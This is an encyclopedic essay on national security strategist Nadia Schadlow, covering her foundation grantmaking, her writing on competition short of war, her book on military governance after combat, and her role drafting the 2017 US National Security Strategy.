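# Nadia Schadlow: Career, Book and National Security Work

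## Education, the Pentagon and the Smith Richardson Foundation

Nadia Schadlow is an American national security strategist who led the drafting of the 2017 National Security Strategy, the public document in which a US administration states its security goals and how it plans to achieve them. She was then on the White House's National Security Council staff, which coordinates foreign and defense policy across departments under the national security adviser. From January to April 2018 she was deputy national security adviser for strategy. She is now a senior fellow at Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington.

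Most of the interest in her career comes from that document. According to MITRE's profile *Nadia Schadlow, Ph.D.*, it was the first such strategy since the end of the Cold War to identify the return of great-power rivalry as a central feature of world politics. (MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government; Schadlow has been a visiting fellow there.) Before working on the draft, she had spent about twenty years helping a private foundation decide which foreign policy research to pay for, and by 2012 she was arguing in print that the United States did not know how to compete with its rivals outside of war. Her early career is therefore evidence of how much of the strategy she brought with her into the White House.

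### Cornell, SAIS and the Pentagon

Schadlow earned a BA in government and Soviet studies at Cornell University, then an MA and a PhD at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington. Eliot Cohen, a scholar of war and civil-military relations, supervised her doctorate on the US Army's record in governing occupied territory.

Strategic studies, Cohen's field, treats war as a political act. Its students ask what a government wanted from the use of force and whether the fighting achieved it. Cohen's books stay close to that question. *Supreme Command* (2002) is about statesmen and soldiers in wartime, and *The Big Stick* (2017) is subtitled "the limits of soft power and the necessity of military force." (Soft power is influence by attraction, through culture, aid and diplomacy, for example.) Schadlow shares the doubts about soft power, though in her essays she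 wanted to repair the civilian instruments more than to rely on the military ones. Cohen also moved between the university and the government, in a pattern similar to Schadlow's career. According to his biography at CSIS, the Washington think tank where he now holds a chair, he served on the Defense Department's policy planning staff, directed the Air Force's study of the first Gulf War, and spent two years as counselor of the State Department under Condoleezza Rice.

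Her first job in government was as a civil servant in the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the mainly civilian staff that helps the defense secretary make policy and run the Pentagon. She worked on the Soviet Union and then on newly independent Ukraine. Ukraine had a large part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal on its soil when the Soviet Union collapsed, and Washington had to build a relationship with the new state.

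Schadlow's published biographies do not give exact dates for this period. Hudson Institute's page *Nadia Schadlow* mentions the Defense Department without saying when she was there, and neither MITRE nor the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a think tank in Philadelphia, gives a year for her doctorate. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, so she had probably joined OSD before then. She cannot have finished her doctorate under Cohen before 1990, because he has taught at SAIS only since that year and the last of her dissertation's thirteen cases is Operation Just Cause, the American invasion of Panama in December 1989. By about 1997 she was at the Smith Richardson Foundation.

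### Grantmaking at Smith Richardson

H. Smith Richardson and Grace Jones Richardson established the foundation in 1935 to contribute to public debate and address policy problems facing the United States. It pays for think-tank studies, books and conferences, and sometimes for fieldwork by doctoral students. The Maxwell School's notice *Elise Roberts awarded grant from the Smith Richardson Foundation*, for instance, describes a grant for a Syracuse political scientist to travel to three cities in Sierra Leone and Côte d'Ivoire. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Interview with Nadia Schadlow*, which dates from after Schadlow left the White House, gives the foundation's assets as $726 million and her time there as 20 years.

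She was a senior program officer in the International Security and Foreign Policy Program. A foundation's program officers identify questions worth funding, develop proposals with the people who might answer them, and manage the grants. Biographies from her years at the foundation call her a senior program officer, but some later ones give her a higher title. MITRE calls her a senior executive of the foundation, and PolicyEd's *Nadia Schadlow*, a page from the Hoover Institution's education site, calls her an executive.

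In the interview with Philanthropy Roundtable, she said the work mattered because officials deal with events as they arrive, rarely have time for long assessments, and so depend on outside experts who do. Those experts need money, and few foundations besides Smith Richardson have made national security a priority since the end of the Cold War. She advised donors to ask people in the field where the gaps were, build programs to fill them, and get specialists who "are often stovepiped" into separate disciplines to compare notes. She also thought donors should take risks that a government would avoid. The subjects she thought needed study at the time included the design of international institutions, competition between democracies and authoritarian states, and the economic and security implications of artificial intelligence.

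Schadlow said donors could judge whether their funding had worked by following the books that came out and the policy debates that grew up around them, looking at quality more than quantity. As an example, she cited donor-funded studies of missile defense's effect on deterrence, which she considered very influential. She also credited philanthropists with building most of the Soviet studies field during the Cold War and with driving much of the later work on counterinsurgency, which she said led to better approaches in Iraq and Afghanistan. She was judging grantmaking as a grantmaker herself, and her method is better at detecting whether a book shaped a debate than whether it improved a policy.

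FPRI lists four grant portfolios that she helped to create:

- how the US military could do better at stabilizing and rebuilding countries after combat;
- support for networks of moderates in important Muslim-majority countries;
- the problem of Islamist radicalization;
- alternatives to traditional foreign aid that give local actors a larger part.

The list dates from the decade after September 11, 2001, when American forces were trying to stabilize Iraq and Afghanistan. MITRE's later list covers defense policy, cybersecurity, geopolitical trends and the modernization of foreign assistance. Foreign aid is the only subject that clearly appears on both lists.

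The foundation's support for work on reconstruction included sponsoring RAND's *The Beginner's Guide to Nation-Building* (2007). RAND, a research organization with long ties to the Pentagon, meant it as a practical manual. *The Beginner's Guide* divides a nation-building mission into soldiers, police, rule of law, humanitarian relief, governance, economic stabilization, democratization and development. Its authors, among them RAND's Keith Crane and Seth Jones, set out how to organize each part, how much of it a mission was likely to need and what it would probably cost. They drew mainly on 16 operations that the United States or the United Nations had led since the Second World War. Despite these estimates, they wrote in the conclusion, which RAND (2007) quoted when it released the guide, that contact with the society under reconstruction would upset any plan. They advised planners to match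 objectives to the available resources and stay flexible enough to handle unexpected problems.

RAND credits the foundation but does not name a program officer, so the guide shows what the foundation supported in this field but not Schadlow's personal role. It also shows how a grant could reach policymakers, because the RAND division that produced it also worked for OSD, the Joint Staff and the military services, which would have to plan the next operation.

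The foundation also sponsored RAND's main study of Muslim moderates, *Building moderate Muslim networks*, according to the study's library record. In *RAND Proposes Blueprint for Building Moderate Muslim Networks*, Rabasa, Benard and colleagues (2007) argued that radicals were a minority in the Muslim world but had networks across the Middle East, Europe and North America and used the threat of violence to silence opponents. Moderates were more numerous but lacked that organization. The researchers looked back to the early Cold War, when the US government funded anticommunist groups in Europe. They found that the government had acted much like a foundation, funding projects that served its objectives and then not interfering. They proposed doing this again with liberal academics, young religious scholars, community activists, women's groups and journalists, starting in places such as Southeast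 Asia and Turkey, where there was more freedom to work.

The Cold War analogy was the weak part. The researchers conceded that the Soviet Union had been a state with borders and a government, while the jihadist movement consisted of scattered, shadowy groups. Their plan also required American officials to tell true moderates from extremists posing as moderates, using criteria the government had not yet developed. A review of *Building Moderate Muslim Networks* in the Air Force's journal, *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, judged the attempt to apply Cold War methods a mixed success.

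While at the foundation, Schadlow served on the Defense Policy Board from September 2006 to June 2009. The board's members, mostly former officials, retired officers and scholars, keep their regular jobs and give the secretary of defense independent advice on defense policy. Her term began under Donald Rumsfeld, ran through the surge of American troops into Iraq, and ended five months into the Obama administration. She saw the wars of that period from inside the Pentagon while helping to fund research on how to conduct them.

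### Essays on competition short of war

Schadlow's own article *Competitive Engagement* (2013) most clearly shows the thinking behind the foreign aid portfolio. It led the fall issue of Orbis, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's journal, and the editor introduced it in *Editor's Corner Fall 2013* (2013) as an argument about the militarization of US foreign policy. Schadlow wrote that Washington relied too much on its armed forces because its other instruments were weak, and that force could not achieve many political, economic and ideological outcomes. Her explanation for the weakness was less common. She thought Americans treated aid and diplomacy as technical help to a grateful public, when in almost every country somebody was contesting how to run the schools, the clinics and the economy.

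She had made the argument more briefly in *Competitive Engagement*, published in Small Wars Journal the day before the 2012 U.S. presidential election. She wrote that a girls' school in Afghanistan or a health clinic in Sudan is a political act because it gives power to one group over another. Other governments, she argued, understood this. China had more consulates than the United States, was putting billions of dollars into public diplomacy, and offered aid and debt cancellation with "no strings attached." Iran courted Shia communities abroad through its culture ministry. Russia, in a phrase she quoted, tried to "coerce into friendship."

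She asked for three changes. First, civilian agencies needed a culture of expecting opposition to any program from the start. She noted that the word "compete" did not appear in the latest strategic plans of the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Second, the agencies needed to learn who the local leaders were, who backed them from outside and what they wanted, as the military does before it deploys. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote political analysis that was too broad to be of much use to someone running a program in a province. Third, officials in the field needed the authority to adjust as their own presence changed the situation. She borrowed this idea from the army's "mission command," the practice of pushing decisions down to the lowest level that can make them.

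The call for mapping is the strongest of these, since an agency can act on it and later check whether it helped. The point about vocabulary is weak, because an agency can compete without using the word. Some readers of the journal had larger objections. One warned against treating influence as a contest with a winner and a loser, because other players have legitimate interests and too much foreign influence breeds a backlash. Schadlow's own example gives this warning some support. She said Egypt arrested people who supported civic groups because its leaders saw such help as interference in their internal contests. An American aid program that openly set out to compete would have confirmed their suspicion.

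Another reader, writing as Move Forward, doubted her Cold War precedents because the United States had given extensive aid to the Shah's Iran and to Afghanistan in the 1950s and 1960s but gained little lasting influence. The same reader cited a Guardian article about a 64-mile road between Gardez and Khost in Afghanistan. The road's expected cost had reached $176 million, two and a half times the first budget, and some of the security money had gone to a warlord with links to the insurgents. Move Forward took this as proof that civilians cannot deliver aid in a war without soldiers to protect them. It also fits Schadlow's complaint, since a donor with a better understanding of local loyalties would have been more likely to know who was receiving its money.

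Some defense analysts supported the idea. The Lexington Institute's *U.S. Military Retrenchment Requires Smarter Use Of Other Tools Of Power* used it to explain what the civilian agencies lacked.

A year after the Orbis article, *Peace and War* (Schadlow, 2014) applied the argument to the Obama administration's record. The essay ran in War on the Rocks, an online magazine for defense specialists. Schadlow wrote that President Obama wanted to rely less on military force but had left himself with almost no other option. She described the space between war and peace as "a landscape churning with political, economic, and security competitions," and argued that a government that stayed out of it would notice a problem only when fighting began.

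Libya was her clearest case. The American-led coalition helped overthrow the dictator in 2011 with no substantive plan for political order afterward, and Washington took about two years to begin considering a mission to train Libyan security forces. In Iraq, the administration treated the departure of the last American troops as the end of the war, though Iraq's communities were still struggling for power. She compared this to George W. Bush's "mission accomplished" speech of 2003. In Europe, Americans assumed that competition had ended with the Cold War, but Moscow, too weak to match the United States militarily, kept competing by political and diplomatic means. Washington was surprised when Russia moved against Ukraine.

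Schadlow wrote that isolationists on the right also equated American power with military power, but wanted less of it. She asked whether the Republicans in Congress who were calling for strikes on the Islamic State would support the diplomacy that had to follow. She did not want a smaller army, because she thought strong land forces could reassure allies and deter enemies without fighting, and so give diplomats room to work.

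The essay's evidence is uneven. On Libya, Schadlow could cite the president's regret at having neglected the requirements of stability. She blamed the American withdrawal from Iraq on a narrow view of what armies are for, but left out the 2008 agreement in which the Bush administration had promised to withdraw all American troops by the end of 2011. On Syria, she saw a missed chance. Samantha Ravich, a former adviser to Vice President Cheney, had observed that Saudi Arabia was interested in working with Washington against the Assad government as early as 2006, and Schadlow reasoned that early help to the opposition would have given the United States more influence when civil war broke out in 2011. It might have, but it might also have brought the war on sooner, a possibility she did not discuss. The essay also gives no rule for choosing among contests, and a country that tried to compete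 everywhere at once would soon run short of money and attention.

As the Trump administration prepared to take office, Schadlow returned to the theme in War on the Rocks and credited the Orbis article with some of the ideas. Critics complained that the new team had plenty of business experience but little government experience. Schadlow thought the business experience was a strength, because US foreign policy had to learn to adapt and compete as firms do under market pressure. The comparison is limited, because a firm can tell from its sales whether it is competing well, while an embassy or aid mission has no measure that prompt. She joined the NSC staff in March 2017.

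## War and the Art of Governance: her book on governing after combat

Schadlow used the title *War and the Art of Governance* for three works. The first was her SAIS dissertation, which covers 13 cases of reconstruction by the US Army, from the Mexican War of the 1840s to Panama in 1989. The second was an article in the autumn 2003 issue of *Parameters*, the Army War College's quarterly, which appeared about half a year after American troops took Baghdad. The third was her book, which Georgetown University Press published in March 2017. It covers 15 cases and extends through Afghanistan and Iraq.

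In *Turning Battlefield Victory Into Strategic Success*, a review for The Strategy Bridge, Army officer Joe Buccino described the book as an extension of the 2003 article on the lack of planning for Iraq after Saddam Hussein. But Schadlow first studied the problem in cases that ended in 1989, so she had probably worked out much of her argument before she turned to Iraq.

Reviewers describe the cases differently. Gary Anderson, a retired Marine colonel who advised on governance in Iraq and Afghanistan, wrote in The Washington Times (2017) that they were 15 American conflicts, but they come from ten wars and interventions. The Second World War alone supplies Italy, Germany, Japan and Korea. The table of contents has 13 headings for cases, which makes 15 cases if one counts Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines separately under the Spanish-American War. Without Afghanistan and Iraq there are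 13, as in the dissertation. The two sets may still differ slightly, because in 2010 Schadlow listed Grenada (1983) among the Army's governance operations, and the book has no heading for it.

### From victory to political order

Schadlow uses "governance operations" to mean the military and political work that armed forces do during and after combat to establish and sustain a desired political order. Law & Liberty's *Being Ready to Restore Order Is Crucial to Winning Wars* summarizes the soldiers' tasks as restoring law and order, rebuilding essential infrastructure and helping to revive a civil society that can support the new government.

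Schadlow argues that a government fights for a political result, so it has not won until a political order that serves that result is in place. She writes that such an order requires "control over territory and the hard work of building local government institutions" (quoted in Pennell's 2017 review for DefenceReport). In her view, only the Army can take territory, hold it and keep it stable on the necessary scale for long enough to hand it over to a new government.

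Schadlow had explained the importance of territory ten years earlier in *Root's Rules* (2007), an essay for The American Interest. She used "area security" to mean that the enemy cannot attack American troops and residents can safely leave their homes. Without it, she argued, enemies get a foothold and undo what the fighting achieved. In Panama in 1989, American troops unsure of their role watched looting that reportedly cost the country $1 billion. Nobody seriously examined that failure, she wrote, and much the same thing happened in Baghdad in April 2003.

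The claim that only the Army can do the job rests mostly on manpower. In *Organizing to Compete in the Political Terrain* (Schadlow, 2010), a monograph for the Army War College, she noted that the government's new civilian corps for reconstruction would have about 250 active members, with 2,000 more on standby and 2,000 in reserve. The State Department's vacancy rate was twice as high at hardship posts as at others. In the 2007 essay, she had cited informal data indicating that many officials of the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), the American-led body that governed Iraq after the invasion, stayed only six months to a year. The military can order its people to go to a war zone and stay there, while civilian agencies had mostly relied on volunteers.

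These figures show that the civilian agencies were too small for the job, but Congress could have made them larger. Pennell, a career foreign service officer, agreed that they could not match the military but concluded that Washington should maintain or increase their funding, even at the military's expense. This would also suit the American tradition of keeping soldiers out of politics. Schadlow had already partly answered this argument in the 2010 monograph. She wrote that more civilians would bring useful expertise, but that the State Department would need considerable time to learn to work in war zones and that a larger civilian corps would not settle who was in charge. Her answer is good for a war next year but weaker for one in twenty years, because a determined Congress could build up the civilian agencies by then.

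### The denial syndrome

Schadlow sees governing as part of war, and she blames the United States' frequent improvisation of it on what she calls "American denial syndrome," which has four sources. Americans worry that giving soldiers political power, even abroad, is dangerous for a democracy. They dislike colonialism and are uneasy about ruling other peoples. They think civilians should lead the work of government even in a war zone. And Army officers have traditionally seen their profession as fighting, or what the political scientist Samuel Huntington called "the management of violence."

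Mackubin Thomas Owens described the cost of the belief in civilian leadership in the Washington Examiner's *The Morning After* (2017). The Army never built a lasting capacity for governance, and the government never gave the civilian departments enough resources to build one either. (Owens was a sympathetic reader. He edits Orbis, which had published her *Competitive Engagement*.)

The Bureau of Insular Affairs, whose history Schadlow told in The American Interest, illustrates how the Army lost what it had learned. In December 1898, after the war with Spain, the War Department set up an office of four officers and 44 civilian employees to oversee Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines. The office became a bureau in 1902 under Elihu Root, the secretary of war, but the department made little use of it to prepare for other occupations. American troops started almost from scratch when they occupied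 part of the Rhineland after the First World War, and Colonel Irwin Hunt wrote in his report that the lessons of earlier occupations "seemingly have not been learned." In 1939 Congress moved the bureau to the Interior Department. The War Department then entered the Second World War with almost no capacity to think about occupations, though by the end of the war it was running four of the largest in its history.

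The syndrome explains this forgetting better than it explains the exceptions. Americans held all four attitudes in 1942, and President Roosevelt for a time wanted civilians to take the lead, according to the Claremont Review of Books. Yet within a few years the Army had built a large organization for military government. Anderson wrote in The Washington Times that this happened because the Roosevelt administration knew it would have to replace the enemy governments completely and saw no other way to do that in the short term. If he is right, a clear political aim can overcome the syndrome, and the politicians who set those aims matter at least as much as the Army's culture.

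### Germany and Iraq

Germany is one of Schadlow's main examples of success. The Army began preparing early, publishing its first field manual on military government in June 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war, and opening a school of military government in 1942. It also added a civil affairs section, G-5, to its higher headquarters. As the front moved forward, operations officers handed captured areas over to civil affairs officers while full-scale fighting continued a few miles away.

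Schadlow also stresses that the wartime Army put one person in charge. In the 2010 monograph, she quotes a September 1942 message in which General Eisenhower called it "essential that final authority in all matters in the theater rest in me." After the German surrender, General Lucius Clay became military governor and eventually controlled both the occupation and the remaining combat forces. The Army created new political authorities, held elections and reformed the courts and schools. Clay hoped for a short occupation but could find no other organization large enough and willing to do the job, so he built one that a civilian department could later take over intact.

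In Iraq, American planners divided the campaign into phases and put stabilization in Phase IV, after combat. Schadlow calls the idea that stabilization comes after combat a "basic fallacy." One result, according to Anderson, was that General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, assumed somebody else was planning for Phase IV. Then the looting started. Colonel Teddy Spain, whose military police brigade had shrunk that spring, later said he could have controlled the streets of Baghdad much better with more troops. Insurgents exploited the vacuum, and infantry units had to improvise local government, usually without explicit orders. The specialists' qualifications varied. One officer told Schadlow that the "economics officer" in a civil affairs unit had been a loan application administrator for a federal housing office in Louisiana.

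Nobody in Iraq had authority over both the civilian and military efforts. Paul Bremer ran the CPA, and the generals had a separate chain of command. Schadlow called this arrangement "divide and fail," as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books. Washington's remedy was "unity of effort," in which agencies coordinate their work without a common superior. Schadlow criticized this approach, writing in The American Interest that coordination is "an exchange of information, not an action plan."

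In a 2017 review in the journal PRISM, *War and the Art of Governance*, Ronald Neumann agreed with Schadlow about the command arrangements but qualified her account of Iraq. Neumann, a retired diplomat, had served in Iraq from February 2004 to mid-2005 and then as ambassador to Afghanistan. After Iraq regained its sovereignty, one American reconstruction office reported to the embassy and another to the Defense Department. Schadlow attributed the split to civilian resistance to military oversight. Neumann, who had been peripherally involved in the decision, recalled that some foreign donors were willing to continue their projects under the embassy's office but not under the Pentagon's, so a single military command might have driven them away.

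The comparison with Germany supports Schadlow's case for early planning, but Germany and Iraq differed in much more than how well the United States had prepared. The Germans had lost a total war and did not mount a serious insurgency, whereas Iraq's communities were fighting over who would rule. Neumann also noted that Schadlow gives almost no detail on the German reforms or how well they worked. She reports that the Army carried them out, but readers have to take it largely on trust that Army control was why they succeeded.

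### The five recommendations

Schadlow ends the book with five recommendations:

1. Civilian and military leaders should accept that politics is part of every war, and plan for the political outcome from the start.
2. A single chain of command should control both the military and the political effort in a theater of war.
3. Civilians should make policy, but the Army should have operational control over governance operations during the war.
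4. Leaders should not expect to reach political goals from a distance with drones and raids.
5. The military, and the Army especially, should keep permanent organizations that are ready to govern.

Pennell counts six because he lists her warning about military technology separately. Anderson wrote that she "wisely makes no military recommendations," but this seems to conflict with her asking the Army to take control of governing.

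Permanent organizations would require the largest change inside the Army. Most civil affairs units are in the reserves, and the main active-duty ones belong to Special Operations Command, so the officers who plan conventional wars tend to treat governing as somebody else's job. Schadlow does not set out a plan for reorganizing these units. The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books presumed that she wanted civil affairs back in the regular Army, but also reported her finding that ordinary units with no special training had governed best. The two ideas are in tension. A permanent staff could write the manuals and plans that ordinary units need, as the Army did before it reached Germany, but its existence could also give the rest of the Army another excuse to ignore governing.

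### Objections and replies

Most reviewers accepted the main claim. Scales (2017), in the Wall Street Journal, thought she had argued convincingly that only soldiers can govern well after combat. Buccino, the least impressed, wrote in The Strategy Bridge that her account of Afghanistan and Iraq added nothing particularly new to earlier books by journalists such as George Packer and Tom Ricks. He also found it odd that a history of failures in military governance had no study of Vietnam.

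The omission is serious. Schadlow's Cold War chapter goes from the Dominican Republic in 1965 to Panama in 1989, although the Americans in South Vietnam had nearly every problem she describes elsewhere, including divided authority and dozens of organizations following their own plans. Buccino added that bad memories of Vietnam were one root of the denial syndrome. Schadlow does not appear to have explained why she left the war out. She may have thought it did not fit because the Americans were supporting a South Vietnamese government rather than governing the country themselves, but the same was true of most of the war in Afghanistan.

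Schadlow had earlier written admiringly about one part of the American effort in Vietnam. In 1967 President Johnson's administration put all the programs meant to win over the countryside into one organization, Civil Operations and Revolutionary Development Support (CORDS). Its civilian head, Robert Komer, served directly under General William Westmoreland, the military commander. Soldiers and civilians worked under one another and wrote each other's efficiency reports, and joint teams operated in all 250 districts and 44 provinces. In The American Interest, Schadlow called CORDS "an excellent place to start" for anyone designing a single chain of command. She thought it had come too late to make a critical difference, and that the war's bitter legacy had kept the government from absorbing the model. She and Buccino largely agree on the effect of those memories.

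But CORDS is also a hard case for her argument. It had the integrated command she recommends, and South Vietnam still fell in 1975. Perhaps it did come too late, or perhaps no American organization, however well run, could make up for a weak and corrupt allied government. In a chapter on Vietnam, she would have had to choose between these explanations, and the choice matters for Afghanistan.

The book also does not discuss the end of conscription. The Army had 1.6 million soldiers in 1968, 771,000 in 1978 and about 460,000 when the book came out. Today's volunteer force cannot spare large numbers of troops to occupy a country for years, as a conscript army could. In the 2007 essay, Schadlow wrote that what kind of forces should secure Iraq was a more relevant question than how many. In the book, she warned that failing to size forces for stability operations makes prolonged wars more likely.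 So she accepted that numbers matter, but did not say where a much smaller Army would find the soldiers.

Neumann's main question was how soldiers would acquire the local knowledge and political guidance they need to govern. The book cites the work of H. R. McMaster, later her superior at the White House, in the Iraqi city of Tal Afar as an example of successful improvisation. Neumann had seen less successful improvisation. Early in the war, American division commanders set up local security forces in southern Iraq on their own initiative, which often strengthened Shia militias. Some of these forces joined the revolt of April 2004, and men with American-supplied uniforms and weapons fired on Neumann in Najaf. In both Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders built schools and clinics without asking how the local government would staff or supply them, and many fell into disuse.

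Schadlow had offered part of an answer in The American Interest. Officers generally spent at most three years on an assignment, she wrote, and one who had come to understand Afghan society might go next to Korea. She wanted a personnel system that rewarded regional knowledge instead of punishing it. That would help, but it would take years. She was more optimistic about the military in her 2012 essay on competition, where she told civilian agencies to study local leaders before they arrived, as the military did. But Neumann, who returned to Afghanistan many times after he retired, found "a pronounced lack of understanding about local power dynamics" in American commands there.

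He also pointed out that running an occupied country is much simpler for soldiers than working alongside a sovereign government, which diplomats are better trained to do. Schadlow's best example of the second situation is Afghanistan in 2003. The American commander, Lieutenant General David Barno, moved his office next to Ambassador Zalmay Khalilzad's in the embassy, and the two created a joint planning staff. In her 2010 monograph, Schadlow counted this as an early success, but an ad hoc one that depended on two extraordinary people. Neumann preferred to give the ambassador more power, in combination with the military. Schadlow does not seem to have responded to that proposal.

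Buccino also questioned the purpose of the wars. According to his review in The Strategy Bridge, Schadlow believed that a fully planned and resourced governance effort could have prevented the kind of violence Iraq saw in 2004. He thought the real mistake was deciding to change the regime. In his view, the Shia majority would have revolted if the coalition had left the Sunnis and the Baath Party in power, and building an army of both Sunnis and Shia would have taken at least a decade under any plan.

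The book does not examine whether the American goals were realistic, and no later reply from Schadlow on this point is known. The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books noted in her defense that she neither applauds the two interventions nor endorses using the military to spread democracy. Buccino's view that Iraq would have turned out about the same is also a guess. A smaller claim than the one he attributes to her is easier to defend: more military police and a single chain of command would probably have limited the looting and slowed the insurgency, whatever happened to the new Iraqi state.

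Buccino also feared that an Army prepared to govern would tempt politicians to overthrow more governments. Schadlow's answer in the book, as Law & Liberty summarizes it, is that generations of American leaders tried to stay out of occupations by not preparing for them, and presidents went to war anyway. Her cases support this, but they are all interventions that took place, so they cannot show how often a lack of preparation kept a president from starting one. In 2010 she had proposed a different restraint, that the United States should hesitate to enter a conflict unless Congress fully understood the political objectives and what they would cost.

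## The National Security Council and the 2017 National Security Strategy

Schadlow's book came out in March 2017, the month she moved to the White House. H. R. McMaster, an Army general who had become President Trump's national security adviser a few weeks earlier, had worked with her for nearly a decade. According to Fox News, he hired her to lead the drafting of the National Security Strategy (NSS).

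### Two White House posts

Schadlow became deputy national security adviser for strategy about a month after the 2017 National Security Strategy came out, but short biographies often merge that post with her earlier job at the National Security Council. FDD's *Schadlow's Strategies* (2023), a podcast page from a Washington think tank, says she drafted the document while in the later post. In Stanford FSI's *Former National Security Advisors Examine America's Evolving National Security Strategy*, the host, Colin Kahl, likewise told McMaster that he had produced it with "your deputy, Nadia Schadlow."

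In 2017 the deputy adviser for strategy was Dina Powell, a former Goldman Sachs partner who had also worked in George W. Bush's White House. Fortune (2017) reported her appointment on March 16. Schadlow was a deputy assistant to the president, according to *Trump's National Security Strategy* (Pentz, 2017), a National Journal briefing from the end of the year.

Powell announced on December 8 that she would leave early in the new year, and Axios published *Meet Nadia Schadlow, Dina Powell's likely successor* (2017) the same day. Politico reported McMaster's choice of Schadlow on January 21, 2018. The Hill's *WH picks new deputy national security adviser for NSC*, citing Politico, said she would have Powell's title but different duties. Powell had urged the appointment. Some advisers thought McMaster would miss Powell's close relationships with Trump, his daughter Ivanka and his son-in-law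 Jared Kushner.

Schadlow held the higher post for about 14 weeks. Trump replaced McMaster with John Bolton, who started on April 9. She spoke with Bolton the next day and resigned. A White House official said she did so "to allow him to build his own NSC leadership team." CNN's *Deputy national security adviser Nadia Schadlow resigns* (2018) reported on April 11 that her last day would be April 27. People close to the NSC had expected her resignation for weeks because she was a close adviser to McMaster. The Washington Times (2018) counted her as the third official to leave under Bolton, after the NSC's spokesman, Michael Anton, and the homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert. In her resignation letter, she told Trump she was particularly proud that he had sent his strategy to Congress earlier than any previous administration, "on time and under budget!"

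In Federal Newswire's *The Evolution of National Security Strategy*, an interview from the Biden years, Schadlow argued that the White House office that writes a strategy should then oversee how the departments carry it out. Bolton's arrival left her little time to do that herself.

### How the team wrote it

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 requires the president to send Congress a national security strategy every year. No president has done so, and there is no set method for writing one. In The Pathway Blog's *Strategy, the Gray Zone, and the Hard Work of Implementation*, Schadlow recalled that she began by reading all the earlier strategies and the foreign policy messages President Nixon sent to Congress in the 1970s. A small team then decided to organize the new strategy around four national interests.

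Her accounts differ slightly on who settled that structure. In CBS News' *Trump had "huge imprint" on National Security Strategy, says author* (December 2018), she said McMaster and Trump determined it early on. Her team prepared briefings for the president's flights, and she briefed him in person on the main ideas. In Statecraft's *How the National Security Strategy Gets Made*, she recalled asking department officials for their views on the four interests, which they then debated. Most likely, the team proposed the structure, McMaster and Trump approved it, and the departments debated its contents.

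Schadlow described the consultation most fully in her Statecraft interview. She held about 12 significant meetings in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the White House. The departments of State, Defense, Treasury and Commerce chose whom to send, usually assistant secretaries or their deputies. Schadlow set the agenda and asked for papers of two or three pages, preferably from people who disagreed with each other, on questions such as how to describe sovereignty or jihadist terrorism. The group then discussed the papers. Inside the NSC, the senior directors for Asia and Russia and specialists in terrorism and homeland security also contributed.

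Schadlow sometimes circulated drafts as PDFs, which made it harder for the departments to edit individual lines. Officials could still point out errors or unclear passages, but she did not want them adding words like "robust" and "leverage." This kept the prose consistent and gave her a good deal of control over it. As a young official at the Pentagon, she had learned that whoever drafts the language first has an advantage, because everyone else has to respond to it.

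The departments disagreed about parts of the strategy. Treasury, which tends to represent financial firms, was less hawkish on China than the NSC staff and the Pentagon. The State Department worried about how other governments would receive the document, and some Europe specialists wanted it to mention the European Union more. The absence of climate change shocked some people. Schadlow explains both omissions by saying that the document had to match the president's priorities. She also got "a lot of pushback" for a line about the pursuit of power in international affairs. The idea stayed in, and the part on military strength opens with "A central continuity in history is the contest for power." She says there were fewer big fights than people wanted to hear about, but officials who lost arguments to her might disagree.

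The White House released the strategy on December 18, 2017, nine months after Schadlow arrived. Three days later, *What to Make of Trump's National Security Strategy* (Inboden, Ashford and colleagues, 2017), a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, assessed it. William Inboden, the journal's editor, congratulated McMaster and his staff, "especially Nadia Schadlow and Seth Center," on drafting it so quickly and getting it through interagency approval. No other new president had issued a strategy in his first year since the 1986 law. The timing mattered because the Pentagon's own strategies draw on this one. Schadlow attributes the speed to her insistence that meetings and processes end.

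Two accounts of the president's part in the final text differ, though both could be true. In a CSIS analysis, *Giving the New National Security Strategy the Attention It Deserves*, Cordesman wrote that Trump had reviewed and altered it "in some depth." But Anton, the NSC spokesman, told reporters, "I can't say that he has read every line and every word," according to coverage that the research blog beSpacific collected.

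Accounts of who wrote the strategy also vary. Pentz named McMaster, Powell and Schadlow as the three main authors, and Axios reported that Powell and Schadlow worked closely on the draft. Inboden left out Powell and included Center, but nobody seems to have publicly described what Center contributed. Schadlow told The Pathway Blog, "It was not my document. It was a White House document." By her account, she ran the consultation and made the final decisions on much of the language, while McMaster and Trump set the priorities.

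### Four pillars and great-power competition

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) is 55 pages long. Its main parts correspond to the four national interests, which the drafters called pillars:

1. Protect the American people, the homeland and the American way of life, with tighter borders, missile defense, better cybersecurity and action against terrorists and criminal organizations abroad.
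2. Promote American prosperity, by cutting regulation and taxes, demanding fair and reciprocal trade, keeping the lead in technology and producing more energy.
3. Preserve peace through strength, with a larger and more modern military, renewed nuclear forces and more competitive diplomacy.
4. Advance American influence, by supporting countries that want to become partners, competing in international organizations and championing American values.

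A final part applies the strategy to six regions of the world.

Schadlow has said that hardly any American president would reject these four interests, and that political disagreement is over how to pursue them. The National Security Strategy's description of the world was more contentious. It said that China and Russia were challenging American power and trying to make the United States less secure and less prosperous. It called both "revisionist powers," states that want to change the international order in their favor. It said that China was trying to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific and spread its state-driven economic model, and that Russia wanted to restore its great-power status and establish spheres of influence near its borders. It also named Iran, North Korea and transnational groups, especially jihadist terrorists, as challengers.

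The 2017 National Security Strategy rejected the assumption behind two decades of American policy that engaging rivals and including them in international institutions and global commerce would make them "benign actors and trustworthy partners." It says, "For the most part, this premise turned out to be false." Its main example was China. Washington had supported China's rise in the belief that joining the postwar order would liberalize it. Instead, according to the strategy, China had expanded its power at the expense of other countries' sovereignty and was building the most capable military in the world after America's, partly through its access to American universities and technology.

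The 2017 National Security Strategy used "great power competition" to mean rivalry among major states through economic and political as well as military means. It said this competition had returned after people dismissed it as a phenomenon of an earlier century. But it did not treat conflict as inevitable, describing Chinese and Russian intentions as "not necessarily fixed" and saying that the United States was ready to cooperate with both countries where interests overlapped.

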